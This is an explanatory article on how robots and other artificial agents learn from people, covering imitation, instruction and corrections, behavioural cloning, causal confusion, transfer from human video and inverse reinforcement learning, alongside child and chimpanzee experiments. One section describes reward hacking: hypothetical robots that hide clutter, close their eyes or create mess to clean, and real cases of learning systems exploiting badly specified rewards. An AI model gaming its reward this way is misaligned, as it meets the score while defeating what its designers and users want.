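# How Artificial Agents Learn Goals, Norms and Skills from Others: Imitation, Instruction and Grounding

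## What it means to learn a goal, a norm or a skill from others

An artificial agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its makers can write its rules by hand, or they can define a score and let the agent learn by trial and error how to score well. An agent can also learn socially, picking up what to do and what to aim for from people or other agents. The agent that learns this way is called the learner, and the human or agent it learns from is called the demonstrator. Robotics, machine learning and developmental psychology all study social learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from work on children.

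### Four ways to teach a robot to clear a table

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot clearing a table by putting dishes and cutlery into a bin and rubbish into the trash. People first steered the robot's arms by remote control through complete clearings, and a neural network learned from the recordings which movements to make for which camera images. Robots often learn by "watching" in this sense. The recordings capture skills that few people could put into words, such as how to grip a plate by its edge or tilt it over the trash so that the scraps slide off. But every recording showed a full clearing, so the network could not learn from them whether to clear the table every time or only when everyone has finished, and the robot put everything away by default.

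Telling the robot what to do does not always fix that. When a user asked for only the trash and not the dishes, a network that went straight from images and words to movements often cleared everything anyway. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025), by another team, describes the same weakness in π0, the model that moved Shi's robots. In its tests, π0 could clear a whole table but struggled to follow instructions, especially unfamiliar ones. Shi and colleagues addressed the problem by splitting the work between two networks. The upper network looks at the scene and the request about once a second and issues a short command, such as to pick up a cup, which the lower network turns into movement. An evaluator who did not know which system was running judged 20 trials per task. The upper network's commands fitted the request and the scene over 40% more often, on average, than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose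 model without the robot training. When a human expert gave the short commands instead, the lower network carried them out almost without fault, so the robot could already make the necessary movements but had lacked a way to connect the request to the right object.

Spoken instructions can also help a learner combine skills it already has. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post by the robotics company where Shi's team worked, describes a robot that tried to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had never done. It got partway when given a single instruction and did much better when a person talked it through each step. Engineers then trained the robot's upper level on those spoken steps, and it learned to produce them itself without new remote-controlled demonstrations. The robot still had to be able to grasp and pull before anyone could talk it through the task.

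Corrections can teach a robot about situations that demonstrations don't cover. Shi's robot, holding a bowl, put it back down when the user said "that's not trash". Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains why such corrections matter. When a robot that has only copied recordings makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation slightly unlike any recording, where it is likely to make a bigger one. An expert who takes over the controls at that point provides an example from the situation in which the robot went wrong. However, experts can only correct mistakes that they notice and have the skill to fix. A spoken correction also doesn't specify how widely it applies. The user may have meant this bowl, all bowls, or anything that somebody is still using.

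Finally, the robot can practise alone and receive a score, though someone has to define how to score it. The score doesn't specify a method, so the robot can do better than its teachers. When Physical Intelligence added practice and corrections to demonstrations, the number of espresso drinks its robot made per hour more than doubled.

### Policies, rewards and why hand-written rewards go wrong

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*, usually written π(*a* | *s*). A reward function assigns a number to situations or actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the total reward over time as high as possible on average. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

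Rewards often arrive late, which makes it hard to tell which action led to them. If the espresso robot picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle, it fails only later, when it tries to insert the holder into the machine. The common remedy is a value function, a second learned model that predicts how well the task will go from the current situation. In chess, it would estimate the chance of winning from the current position. If the estimate rises after an action, the action was probably good. With the bad grasp, the estimate drops long before the robot fails to insert the holder.

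This works well when success is easy to check, as with an assembled box. Most household jobs are harder to score. Even for stacking one toy brick on another, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) lists separate reward terms for reaching the first brick, lifting it above a set height and placing it within a small region on top of the second, plus two more for getting closer along the way. Clearing a table after dinner involves dozens of objects, and the reward would have to distinguish a reusable plastic cup, which is a dish, from a paper cup, which is trash.

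Suppose the designer leaves out the details and rewards the robot for minimising visible clutter. Dharna and colleagues point out that a robot could then score perfectly by pushing everything under the table and into the wrong cupboards. Ten years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes, and another that is rewarded for cleaning and so makes more mess to clean. These robots are hypothetical, but real learning systems behave in similar ways. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts, from the work of over 100 researchers, of learning systems that surprised their makers, many of them by exploiting a badly specified reward or a missing constraint. They chose the cases for interest, so the collection doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that the problem occurs in many branches of machine learning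 and persists in large models trained on internet data.

A designer who wants a machine to keep a home tidy wants many things that no one writes down. A guest who has seen the family tidy up a few times knows most of them, which is the main practical argument for letting machines learn from people. Machines that learn this way may still learn the wrong thing. Shi's simpler robots, which also learned from people, cleared away dishes that the user had asked them to leave.

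### Skill, goal and norm

*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) treats a skill as a goal together with a policy for reaching it. For learning from others, it helps to separate the two, because a learner can acquire one without the other. In the narrower sense, a skill is a way of doing something, such as the grip, the tilt and the order of steps. A goal is an outcome toward which behaviour keeps steering when circumstances change. Suppose a robot has been taught to put dishes in a bin, and someone moves the bin. Carrying the dishes to the bin's new place is evidence that the robot has a goal, whereas dropping them where the bin used to stand shows that it learned only movements. A norm is a behaviour that members of a group expect of each other and whose breach they disapprove of or punish.

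One demonstration can show a goal, a norm and a skill. A waiter clearing a table picks up plates by the rim but leaves the plate of a guest who is still eating. The grip is a skill, the empty table is a goal, and leaving the guest's plate follows a norm. An onlooker sees only the movements and has to infer which is which. The waiter may have forgotten that plate or been unable to reach it, and the grip may also be partly a norm, since diners dislike fingers touching their food.

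The difference matters when the learner has to decide what to keep. A robot with a longer arm may do well to keep the goal and drop the waiter's way of reaching. But keeping only what works is a poor way to learn norms, because many norms contribute nothing to the immediate result. Children seem to handle this by copying more than they need. *Cultural Learning Redux* (Tomasello, 2016) reviews experiments in which children reproduced even the irrelevant steps of an action, which Tomasello explains as a way of affiliating with the group. In other experiments, children learned to play a game one way at one table and another way at a second. When a puppet used the wrong way for its table, they stopped it. Copying alone would not explain this, since it governs only one's own behaviour and a norm applies to the puppet as well.

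### Imitative, instructed and collaborative learning

*Cultural learning* (Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner, 1993) gives the best-known division of human social learning. It defines cultural learning as learning *through* another person: the learner tries to see the situation as the other person sees it, and keeps something of that view afterwards. This excludes much that other people would call social learning. For example, a young chimpanzee may notice a stone and an open nut because its mother has just been cracking nuts, and then work out how to crack them without learning anything from her method. The paper distinguishes three forms of cultural learning, which appear in children at different ages.

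- **Imitative learning** starts at around nine months, when infants begin to treat people as having intentions. The child reproduces both what the adult does and what the adult does it for. Twisting a jar lid without trying to open the jar would be mimicry, and opening it by some method of one's own would be emulation. In one experiment, 14-month-olds who had watched an adult switch on a light by touching a panel with the forehead did the same. No child in the comparison group did it unprompted.
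- **Instructed learning** comes at about four. The child takes in an adult's instructions and later uses them to direct its own behaviour. Younger children also talk to themselves over a puzzle, but the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria found that two- and three-year-olds repeatedly disregarded what they had just told themselves. Four is also roughly the age at which children grasp that another person can hold a false belief, and the three psychologists took both abilities to rest on comparing two points of view.
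- **Collaborative learning** appears at six or seven, between peers neither of whom knows the answer. One child says that the water in the new glass stands higher, the other that the glass is thinner, and between them they work out that the amount has not changed. Nobody has transmitted anything here; the two children have made something new.

Faithful copying matters in this theory because of the ratchet effect. If each generation reliably keeps what the last one worked out, improvements accumulate and no one has to reinvent everything.

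Tomasello has since revised the theory in two ways that matter for machines. The 1993 version treated children as individuals looking for better ways to do things, and Tomasello now thinks it neglected the pressure on them to do things the way their group does. He also sees a less sharp difference between humans and other apes, since apes raised by humans imitate in some of the ways once thought unique to humans, though much less than children do.

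By these definitions, most robot learning from demonstration is not imitative learning. A network can predict the demonstrator's next movement without representing any intention behind it. The air-fryer robot comes closer to instructed learning, at least outwardly, because it later gives itself the teacher's instructions as commands. But that result does not show that the robot compares two points of view, as the psychologists had in mind.

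### From robot imitation to models trained on text

Roboticists had taken up these ideas by the 1990s, when Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn had a learner robot follow a teacher robot, so that the learner sensed much the same things as the teacher while learning the teacher's signals for them. Luc Steels and his colleagues had agents play "language games", in which one agent names an object in a shared scene, the other guesses which object it means, and both adjust their vocabularies depending on whether the guess was right.

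Dautenhahn and Billard also described the field's choice in terms of two developmental psychologists, Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky. Piaget studied how children set their own goals and learn by acting on the physical world. Vygotsky held that the higher mental abilities begin as exchanges between people, which the child then internalises. Colas and colleagues recount that Piaget's ideas strongly influenced AI, and they think the field largely lost sight of Vygotsky's during the 2010s. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) add in *The SocialAI School* that those who still did social research mostly asked how a culture might emerge among artificial agents. Few asked how an agent could enter an existing culture, as a child must.

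Much of this neglect arose because deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with large neural networks, did so well without teachers. The first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, had learned from human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Dharna and colleagues quote its co-creator David Silver as saying that, over 40 days of training, it rediscovered all the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some for better ones of its own.

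Whether an agent needs to learn from others depends on what it is learning. An agent can rediscover corner sequences in Go by itself because they help it win, and the rules determine who has won. But practising alone won't reveal which drawer a family keeps its forks in, because the family could just as well have chosen another. Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner made the same point about words: an infant alone has practically no chance of discovering the arbitrary link between a sound and its meaning.

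Large language models brought human culture back into AI in a different way. They learn first from enormous quantities of text that people have written, and only then, through reinforcement learning, from tasks such as mathematics and programming. Many current robots build on these models. Both networks in Shi's table-clearing robot began as a model of images and text, and learned about arms and grippers afterwards. Children learn in the opposite order. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), Pierre-Yves Oudeyer remarks that infants guess what other people are trying to do, and offer to help, well before they have mastered much language.

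One of the two central questions this history leaves open is what a learner acquires from a demonstrator. A robot that clears every table may have acquired the goal of an empty table, or only a series of movements that happens to leave tables empty, and in ordinary conditions the two look the same. It can also be hard to find the source of what a robot has learned. When engineers at Physical Intelligence tried to establish where their robot had learned what an air fryer is, a long search turned up two short episodes from a home and some footage of a different robot arm. They suspect that part of the knowledge came from the web.

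The other question is how the thing passed on connects to a world that the learner perceives and acts in. For words, this is known as the symbol grounding problem. GPT-4o had been trained on a vast amount of text, including text about tables and dishes. But when Shi and colleagues used it to choose the robot's commands, it often lost track of the situation after the arms began to move, and once told the robot to pick up the "bermuda triangle".

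## Imitation: copying movements, copying results, and acting with a different body

Someone who sees a friend loosen a jar lid under hot water can imitate the friend by using hot water too, or emulate the friend by getting the jar open with a rubber glove. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, distinguish imitation, in which the learner copies some specific aspect of an action's form, from emulation, in which the learner tries to reproduce the result and works out its own movements. Emulation is more flexible, but the learner has to see or guess how the thing works. Imitation doesn't require that understanding, but the learner may copy steps that do nothing.

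### Infants, a lamp and a blanket

In 2002 the psychologists György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király asked why the infants mentioned earlier had copied an adult who switched on a light with her forehead, when they could have used their hands. They repeated the experiment with 14-month-olds, varying only whether the adult's hands were free. For 13 infants, she wore a blanket loosely round her shoulders, which left her hands free as she touched the lamp with her forehead. For 14 others, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket closed with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own heads, compared with only 21% of those who had seen her with her hands occupied.

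The three psychologists concluded that infants judge whether the odd method makes sense. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason, so the method may be worth copying. An adult clutching a blanket has to use her head, but the infant can use its hands instead. On this reading, infants imitate or emulate depending on why they think the adult used her head, which requires some grasp of her goal.

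Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed a simpler explanation. An infant distracted by the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may miss what the head is doing. When they repeated the original experiment, they got much the same result, with ten of 14 infants using their heads after seeing free hands and four of 14 after seeing busy ones. They then let another group get used to the blanket. The adult wore it through five minutes of play, kicking a ball to the infant because her hands were busy. Afterwards, 11 of 15 infants in this group copied the head touch. If infants reason about constraints, they should have copied it as rarely as the first busy-hands group, since they had ample time to notice that the adult wasn't using her hands.

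The reverse test was less clear. When the adult's hands were free but two red smileys stood on the table as a distraction, eight of 15 infants copied her. The researchers could not statistically distinguish this rate from either of the original ones. A defender of the 2002 reading could also argue that five minutes of handless play looks like a game, which makes the head touch seem chosen. But that would be a guess made to save the theory, whereas the attention account predicted the result in advance.

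Others have proposed posture as the explanation. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, so they may copy more readily from an adult whose hands are there too. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, which also found no evidence of rational inference, describes an experiment in which the adult rested each hand on a ball. Infants copied her often, as the posture account predicts. But posture can't explain the results from the infants in Beisert's study who got used to the blanket, because the adult's hands were holding it.

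In both the 2002 experiment and Beisert's, every infant also touched the lamp by hand. Those who used their heads therefore both copied the movement and tried to get the result in their own way, so it is hard to sort children into imitators and emulators.

### Chimpanzees, children and a puzzle box

Horner and Whiten tested whether learners switch between imitation and emulation depending on what they can see. They built two boxes that differed only in that one was opaque and the other transparent. On each box, a small door on the front covered a tube with a reward at the bottom, and a bolt on the top covered a hole that led only to a barrier. The demonstrator removed the bolt and poked a stick into the top hole, then opened the door and fetched the reward. Onlookers could see that the actions on the top were useless only when the box was transparent.

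Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda each watched three demonstrations before their first attempt. Six started with the opaque box and made a median of 59% of their stick insertions into the useless top hole. When they moved to the transparent box, the figure fell to 6%. The other six started with the transparent box and had a median of zero. They mostly kept ignoring the top hole when they moved to the opaque box, so they seem to have remembered what was inside. In a separate test, the chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that couldn't, which suggests they knew a tool has to touch an object to move it.

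Sixteen Scottish nursery-school children, aged three and four, copied the useless steps with both boxes. Psychologists call this over-imitation, which *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* defines as failing to leave unnecessary actions out of a sequence. Horner and Whiten had tried to rule out the possibility that the children were simply obeying the adult. Children in a pilot had said they thought the game was about copying. In the main experiment, the adult therefore told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker and then left the room, but the children still copied the useless steps.

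*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) found a similar difference: chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, and children often reproduced actions. But chimpanzees sometimes imitate actions too. In Horner and Whiten's study, the demonstrator opened the door by lifting it for half of the chimpanzees and by sliding it for the rest. The first group lifted the door a median of 96% of the time, compared with 33% for the second. So the chimpanzees copied how the door was opened, even though they skipped the useless steps. The comparison with children was also a little unfair to the chimpanzees, because the demonstrator was human and only the children were watching their own species.

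Horner and Whiten suggest that children are more susceptible to cultural conventions, which fits Tomasello's view that they copy partly to belong. Copying may also be sensible for a three-year-old, who cannot see how most of the surrounding devices and customs work.

### Behavioural cloning

The usual way to train a robot from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which has no step for separating useful actions from useless ones. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the robotics company Mimic and the carmaker BMW, describes an example from factory work. The team taught a two-armed robot to take foam covers out of a bin and set them in a row of slots.

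1. A person steers the robot through the task many times. At each moment, a computer stores what the cameras show and where the arms are (the situation *s*) together with the command that the person gives (the action *a*).
2. Engineers set up a neural network to serve as the policy, π(*a* | *s*).
3. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over all the recorded pairs.
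4. The robot then runs on its own. It feeds its current camera images into the network, carries out the action that comes out, and looks again.

During training, the network learns to predict a person's commands without reward or trial and error. The effects of its own commands become apparent only when the robot moves.

People do the same job in different ways, which makes the third step harder. Suppose half of the demonstrators reach round the left side of an obstacle and half round the right. A network that minimises its average distance from the recorded movements will produce a movement down the middle and hit the obstacle. Many current robots, including Chisari's, avoid this with flow matching. During training, the computer mixes a recorded action *x* with random noise *z* in varying proportions, (1 − *t*)*x* + *tz*, and the network learns the direction *z* − *x* that leads from the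 action to the noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise, at *t* = 1, and follows the learned directions backwards to *t* = 0. It goes left or right depending on the starting noise. Chisari's robot generates 20 actions at a time, carries out the first eight, and then looks again.

Demonstrators also differ in skill. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.7 model on good, clumsy and failed attempts, but labelled each with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The network learned what both good and bad attempts look like, and at run time the engineers ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes.

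### How small errors add up

A copying robot's small mistakes tend to lead to bigger ones, and in 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps and the robot's error rate per step is ε, measured on situations from the expert's recordings. If the robot stays on the expert's path, it makes at most *T*ε errors on average. But an error may take it off that path, where it has no training, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. Each error can therefore account for up to *T* wrong steps, so the expected total is at most *T* × *T*ε = *T*²ε.

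With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, so a robot that is right 99% of the time may fail at every step. This can happen if the robot always fumbles the first grasp and never recovers. Its error rate on the recordings is exactly 1% because it would do the other 99 steps perfectly. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the task, a robot that cannot recover from any of them loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average, far more than a 1% error rate suggests.

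Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its current policy, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the robot reached. The computer adds these answers to the recordings and retrains the network, and the cycle repeats. The error rate ε is now measured on the situations the robot itself encounters, including those that follow its mistakes. Over *T* steps it makes about *T*ε errors, and if it recovers from each within a step or so, the total number of bad steps also grows as *T*ε. In the example, that is 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step instead of 100.

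The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If a robot drops an egg, the expert's advice can't undo the mistake, and the robot still fails the rest of the task. DAgger is also demanding for the expert, who has to name the right action repeatedly without being in control. In practice, robotics teams often let a person take over when things go wrong, as in the earlier coffee-making example.

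For years, the *T*² penalty was the standard argument against plain behavioural cloning. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this penalty is not inevitable. The old argument holds ε fixed as the task gets longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more examples, and if the same policy governs every step, the robot can learn each step from all of them.

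Suppose the robot trains on log-probabilities, as in the third step above, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the expert's policy is among the *N* that the network could represent. After *n* demonstrations, the chance that the robot departs from the expert at any point in a run is on the order of log *N* / *n*, regardless of the task's length. The robot can lose at most *T* steps by departing, so the expected loss grows at most in proportion to *T*. If the chance of any departure is 1%, the robot loses at most one step on average in a 100-step task. Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, without further assumptions, interactive correction can't improve on this in general. DAgger may still help a great deal in particular cases, such as when the network can't represent the expert's policy exactly.

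Their guarantee suits choices that a learner can match exactly, such as turning left or right. A robot arm's commands are continuous quantities, so a copy is always slightly off. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert moves smoothly and predictably and the physical system damps out small disturbances by itself. The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy based on the current situation alone.

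The proof does not apply to policies that commit to several actions at once or choose their actions partly at random. Chisari's robot does both, as do many others, so engineers seem to have avoided the problem before anyone had stated it. The result is also a worst-case one, showing that some systems behave this way but not how many real tasks do.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A network can also predict the expert's actions very well and still have learned the wrong thing. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine called this causal confusion in a 2019 paper of that name. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts a while, so the light is on in almost every recorded frame in which the driver is braking. A network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, and it predicts braking better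 than a network that has to look for pedestrians. When it drives the car itself, it doesn't start to brake, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied.

To test this, De Haan and his colleagues trained networks to play Atari video games from an expert's recordings and printed the expert's previous action as a small number on the screen. The number helped to predict the expert's next action, but networks trained with it played worse. More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem, since the light and the braking occur together in all of them. Intervening does help. They trained a network that could work with any selection of its inputs, then identified the right selection by letting the network play or by asking the expert about a few well-chosen situations. The chimpanzees had an easier time with the transparent box, where they could see what the stick touched.

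Robots built on video models, which learn to predict how a video continues, have the same weakness. The next second of a kitchen video shows the same room, lighting and camera angle as the last, so a model can predict it well by attending to the room. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the image one such model relied on. It attended to the robot's hand and the object in a successful attempt, but to the forearm in a failed one.

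They then trained the model on pairs of recordings of the same task, usually made in different places. Given the first recording, which showed a person doing the task, and the opening frame of the second, the model had to predict the movements and future images in the second. The first recording's setting helps little with this prediction, but the hand's movement relative to the object is still useful. On a benchmark where a robot watches a human demonstration before it acts, success rose from 40.9% to 68.3% with one underlying video model and from 59.8% to 77.7% with another.

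### Matching one body to another

When a person demonstrates a task by steering a robot's own arms, the recording consists of commands for that robot and needs no translation. But such recordings are slow and expensive to make, while anyone with a camera can film themselves tidying a kitchen. A robot that learns from those films faces the correspondence problem, which is to work out which of its own actions match those of a demonstrator with a different body or viewpoint. Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn, who studied the problem in the early 2000s, pointed out that actions can match in posture, movement or effect on the world. A robot with two-fingered grippers can't match a human hand in all three at once, so it has to copy some results (emulation) without copying the movements that produced them (imitation).

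In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues treated people as another kind of robot when training a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and text and outputs robot movements. Volunteers did household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to compute the position and tilt of an imaginary gripper. The network learned to predict this gripper's path as it would a real one's. The software couldn't reliably measure how far a hand was open, so the robot learned only from robot recordings when to close its gripper.

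For each task, the researchers mixed three to five hours of human video half and half with robot recordings of the most similar task. Something in every test appeared only in the human video:

| Task | New in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
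| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, and no amount of earlier robot training taught the network to sort them. It learned to sort them by colour from the videos of people, and the robot did the sorting with grippers. So the network learned something from the videos about what to do as well as how to move.

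Human video helped only when the network had already trained on a wide variety of robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that had trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety of scenes and tasks in their collection. With none or a quarter, human video didn't help, and on the dresser task it may have done harm at levels up to half. At three quarters and above it clearly helped, and it helped more when the earlier training also included other types of robot.

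The researchers looked for an explanation in the networks' internal representations. With little earlier training, human and robot data occupied separate regions, but these overlapped as the training became more varied. Perhaps a network that has had to relate many scenes and robots to each other can more easily relate the human body to them too. The overlap and the success rates rose together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. The amount of robot data also seems to have grown along with its variety, so it is hard to say whether amount or variety mattered.

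Human video also can't always fully replace data from the robot itself. For the eggs and the dresser, it worked nearly as well as a similar amount of new data from the robot. For clearing the table, the robot scored 25% with human data and 65% with its own. Recordings from a different model of robot also fell short on that task, so the difficulty may be with unfamiliar bodies in general, not just human ones.

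*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding more human video while keeping the robot data fixed. The study varied the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person footage and measured how well a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which also predicts future images, predicted robot movements. Error in wrist position fell by 9.6–20.2%, depending on the network and the robot, but errors in wrist rotation and finger movement did not consistently improve.

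This makes sense if mainly the large movements carry over, such as reaching for a cup and bringing it to the sink. Fine finger movements depend on the particular hand, and tracking software also gets them wrong more often. In a simulated kitchen, the rate of finished tasks rose modestly, from 38.3% to 43.8% for one network and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so the gains amount to 13 or 14 extra successes, and either gain on its own could be due to chance.

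Variety again seemed to matter more than quantity. Networks trained on human video from a single collection had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of networks trained on a similar amount from several sources, although differences in their robot data may have contributed.

In the BMW trial, Chisari and colleagues' robot completed the foam-cover task in 45% of attempts after one hour of demonstrations, 77.5% (31 of 40) after two hours, and 95% after eight. A version of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded in 2.5% of attempts after one hour and 82.5% after 32. With only 40 attempts, the true success rate of Chisari and colleagues' robot after two hours could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%.

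The two hours also don't include the underlying video model's earlier training, first on millions of hours of general footage and then on all of the project's own recordings, including some of the foam-cover task itself. About a quarter of those recordings showed people working in gloves with cameras at the wrists. We can't tell from the trial how much these human videos contributed, because the team didn't train a version without them.

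π0.5 had learned mostly from robots with two-fingered grippers. When the team trained it to mount a control unit on a bracket, it succeeded in 60% of attempts with grippers and in none with human-like hands. With the hands, it completed the early steps but failed to line up the part.

A skill sometimes transfers between robots without new recordings. Physical Intelligence had its π0.7 model fold a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry data. The model did about as well as expert operators controlling that robot to do the task for the first time. The operators also faced a correspondence problem, since they knew how to fold a shirt but had to work out how to do it with the robot's arms.

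### Learning a task from one video

Teaching a robot a new task usually takes some retraining. In August 2026, two companies presented robots that can learn a task from a single demonstration without any change to the network. The demonstration goes into the network's input, much as an example goes into a language model's prompt.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or twisting the lid off a jar, after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Retraining the model very briefly on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%. The company had not trained the model to learn from examples in its input and was surprised that it could.

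The correspondence problem is smaller here than it looks because the human demonstrators used a pair of handheld grippers. The robot saw something close to its own hands, along with a record of how the grippers moved. When people demonstrated with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, it could copy them only in some cases.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model that is trained to infer a demonstrator's goal. During training, its only indication of the task is a video, which may show a different room, angle or body, so the model has to work out the goal to predict the right actions. Staff at the company filmed a person potting a plant, a task S1 had never trained on, and the robot began potting 11 minutes after filming started.

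On unfamiliar tasks, S1 got 66% of the steps right, compared with 9% for a similar model that received written instructions. The model with written instructions did better on familiar tasks when both had little training data (53% compared with 43%), but fell behind as the data grew. A model with written instructions needed roughly 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's performance after one, and reached 86% with 2,000.

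The 66% is S1's success rate per step, not per task, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the next step. If each step succeeded or failed independently, S1 would complete a ten-step task without a failure less than 2% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher, since S1 often tries again after a mistake and failures may cluster in a few hard steps.

Skild AI believes S1 treats a demonstration as a goal rather than a path to reproduce, which would make it an emulator. In one of the company's examples, a video showed someone watering a plant with a watering can. S1 had only a cup of water, so it used that. In another, the demonstrator filled a glass with juice, but the robot's glass was already nearly full, so the robot topped it up. When a demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot put its egg down carefully.

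These cases are hand-picked, and one of the company's own measurements suggests that S1 copies part of the demonstrator's method as well as the goal. S1 coped well when objects were in different places from those in the video, or were replaced by others with the same use. But its success rate dropped considerably when the layout forced it to do half of the actions with the opposite arm from the one the video implied. The test scenes were equally close to the training data throughout, so the drop must come from the mismatch with the video. The demonstrator's choice of arm should make no difference to a learner that had taken only the goal from the demonstration.

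## Inferring goals from behaviour, and whose goals they become

To reproduce a demonstrator's result, a learner has to know what the demonstrator intended, and demonstrators sometimes fail, like the one who dropped an egg in front of Skild AI's robot. From about 18 months, toddlers seem to recognise the intended result despite such failures.

### Toddlers who finish what an adult could not

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave 18-month-olds five toys he had built for the study. One was a dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard enough. Ten toddlers watched an adult pull at it three times, and each time his hand slipped off the end. He also tried to lower a string of beads into a cylinder, but the beads fell outside. He said nothing about failing and kept his face neutral. These toddlers then performed an average of 4.0 of the five acts the adult had tried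 and failed to do. Ten others who had watched him succeed performed 3.8. Toddlers who had only seen him handle the toys performed 1.0, and those who had seen no demonstration performed 1.2.

In a second experiment, a machine with pincers moved much as the adult's hands had and slipped off the dumbbell in the same way. Of the toddlers who watched the machine, 10% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers see people, but not machines, as having goals, and that they act on the goal rather than the movement.

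The toddlers may have got the idea from the toys themselves. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, hid the adult's actions from one group behind a screen, so these toddlers saw each toy only before and after. They performed the target act within 20 seconds in 48% of trials, which is not reliably different from the 54% for the group that saw failed attempts. In a further experiment, seeing the relevant parts close together was enough to prompt the act. Toddlers who see beads hanging next to a cylinder may therefore work out what to do with them without inferring the adult's goal.

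The evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks. With ten toddlers per group, Huang and colleagues also couldn't distinguish the screen group from toddlers who had only seen the adult handle the toys (25%). The machine is a problem for Huang and colleagues' explanation, because its movements should have given the toddlers the same idea. But Meltzoff tested it with only one toy, and toddlers may find it harder to relate pincers to their own hands.

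### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, partly to model how people and animals learn and partly to give machines a reward that nobody has to write by hand.

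1. A computer records what a person does in each situation, as it would for behavioural cloning.
2. Engineers choose the variables that the reward may depend on, such as whether a cup is full or how far the person has to walk.
3. They assume a rule that connects the person's rewards to her choices.
4. The computer guesses a reward function and works out the value *Q*(*a*) of each action, which includes the rewards that the action makes possible later. The rule then gives the probability of the recorded choices under that guess.
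5. The computer adjusts the guess to make those choices more probable, and returns to the fourth step.
6. A robot uses the finished reward function to plan or to train, perhaps in places where nobody has demonstrated anything.

The last step is the main reason to use this method, because a robot that has learned the reward can work out a new route when someone moves the bin. The method requires a lot of computation, since the fourth step involves solving a reinforcement learning problem for each new guess.

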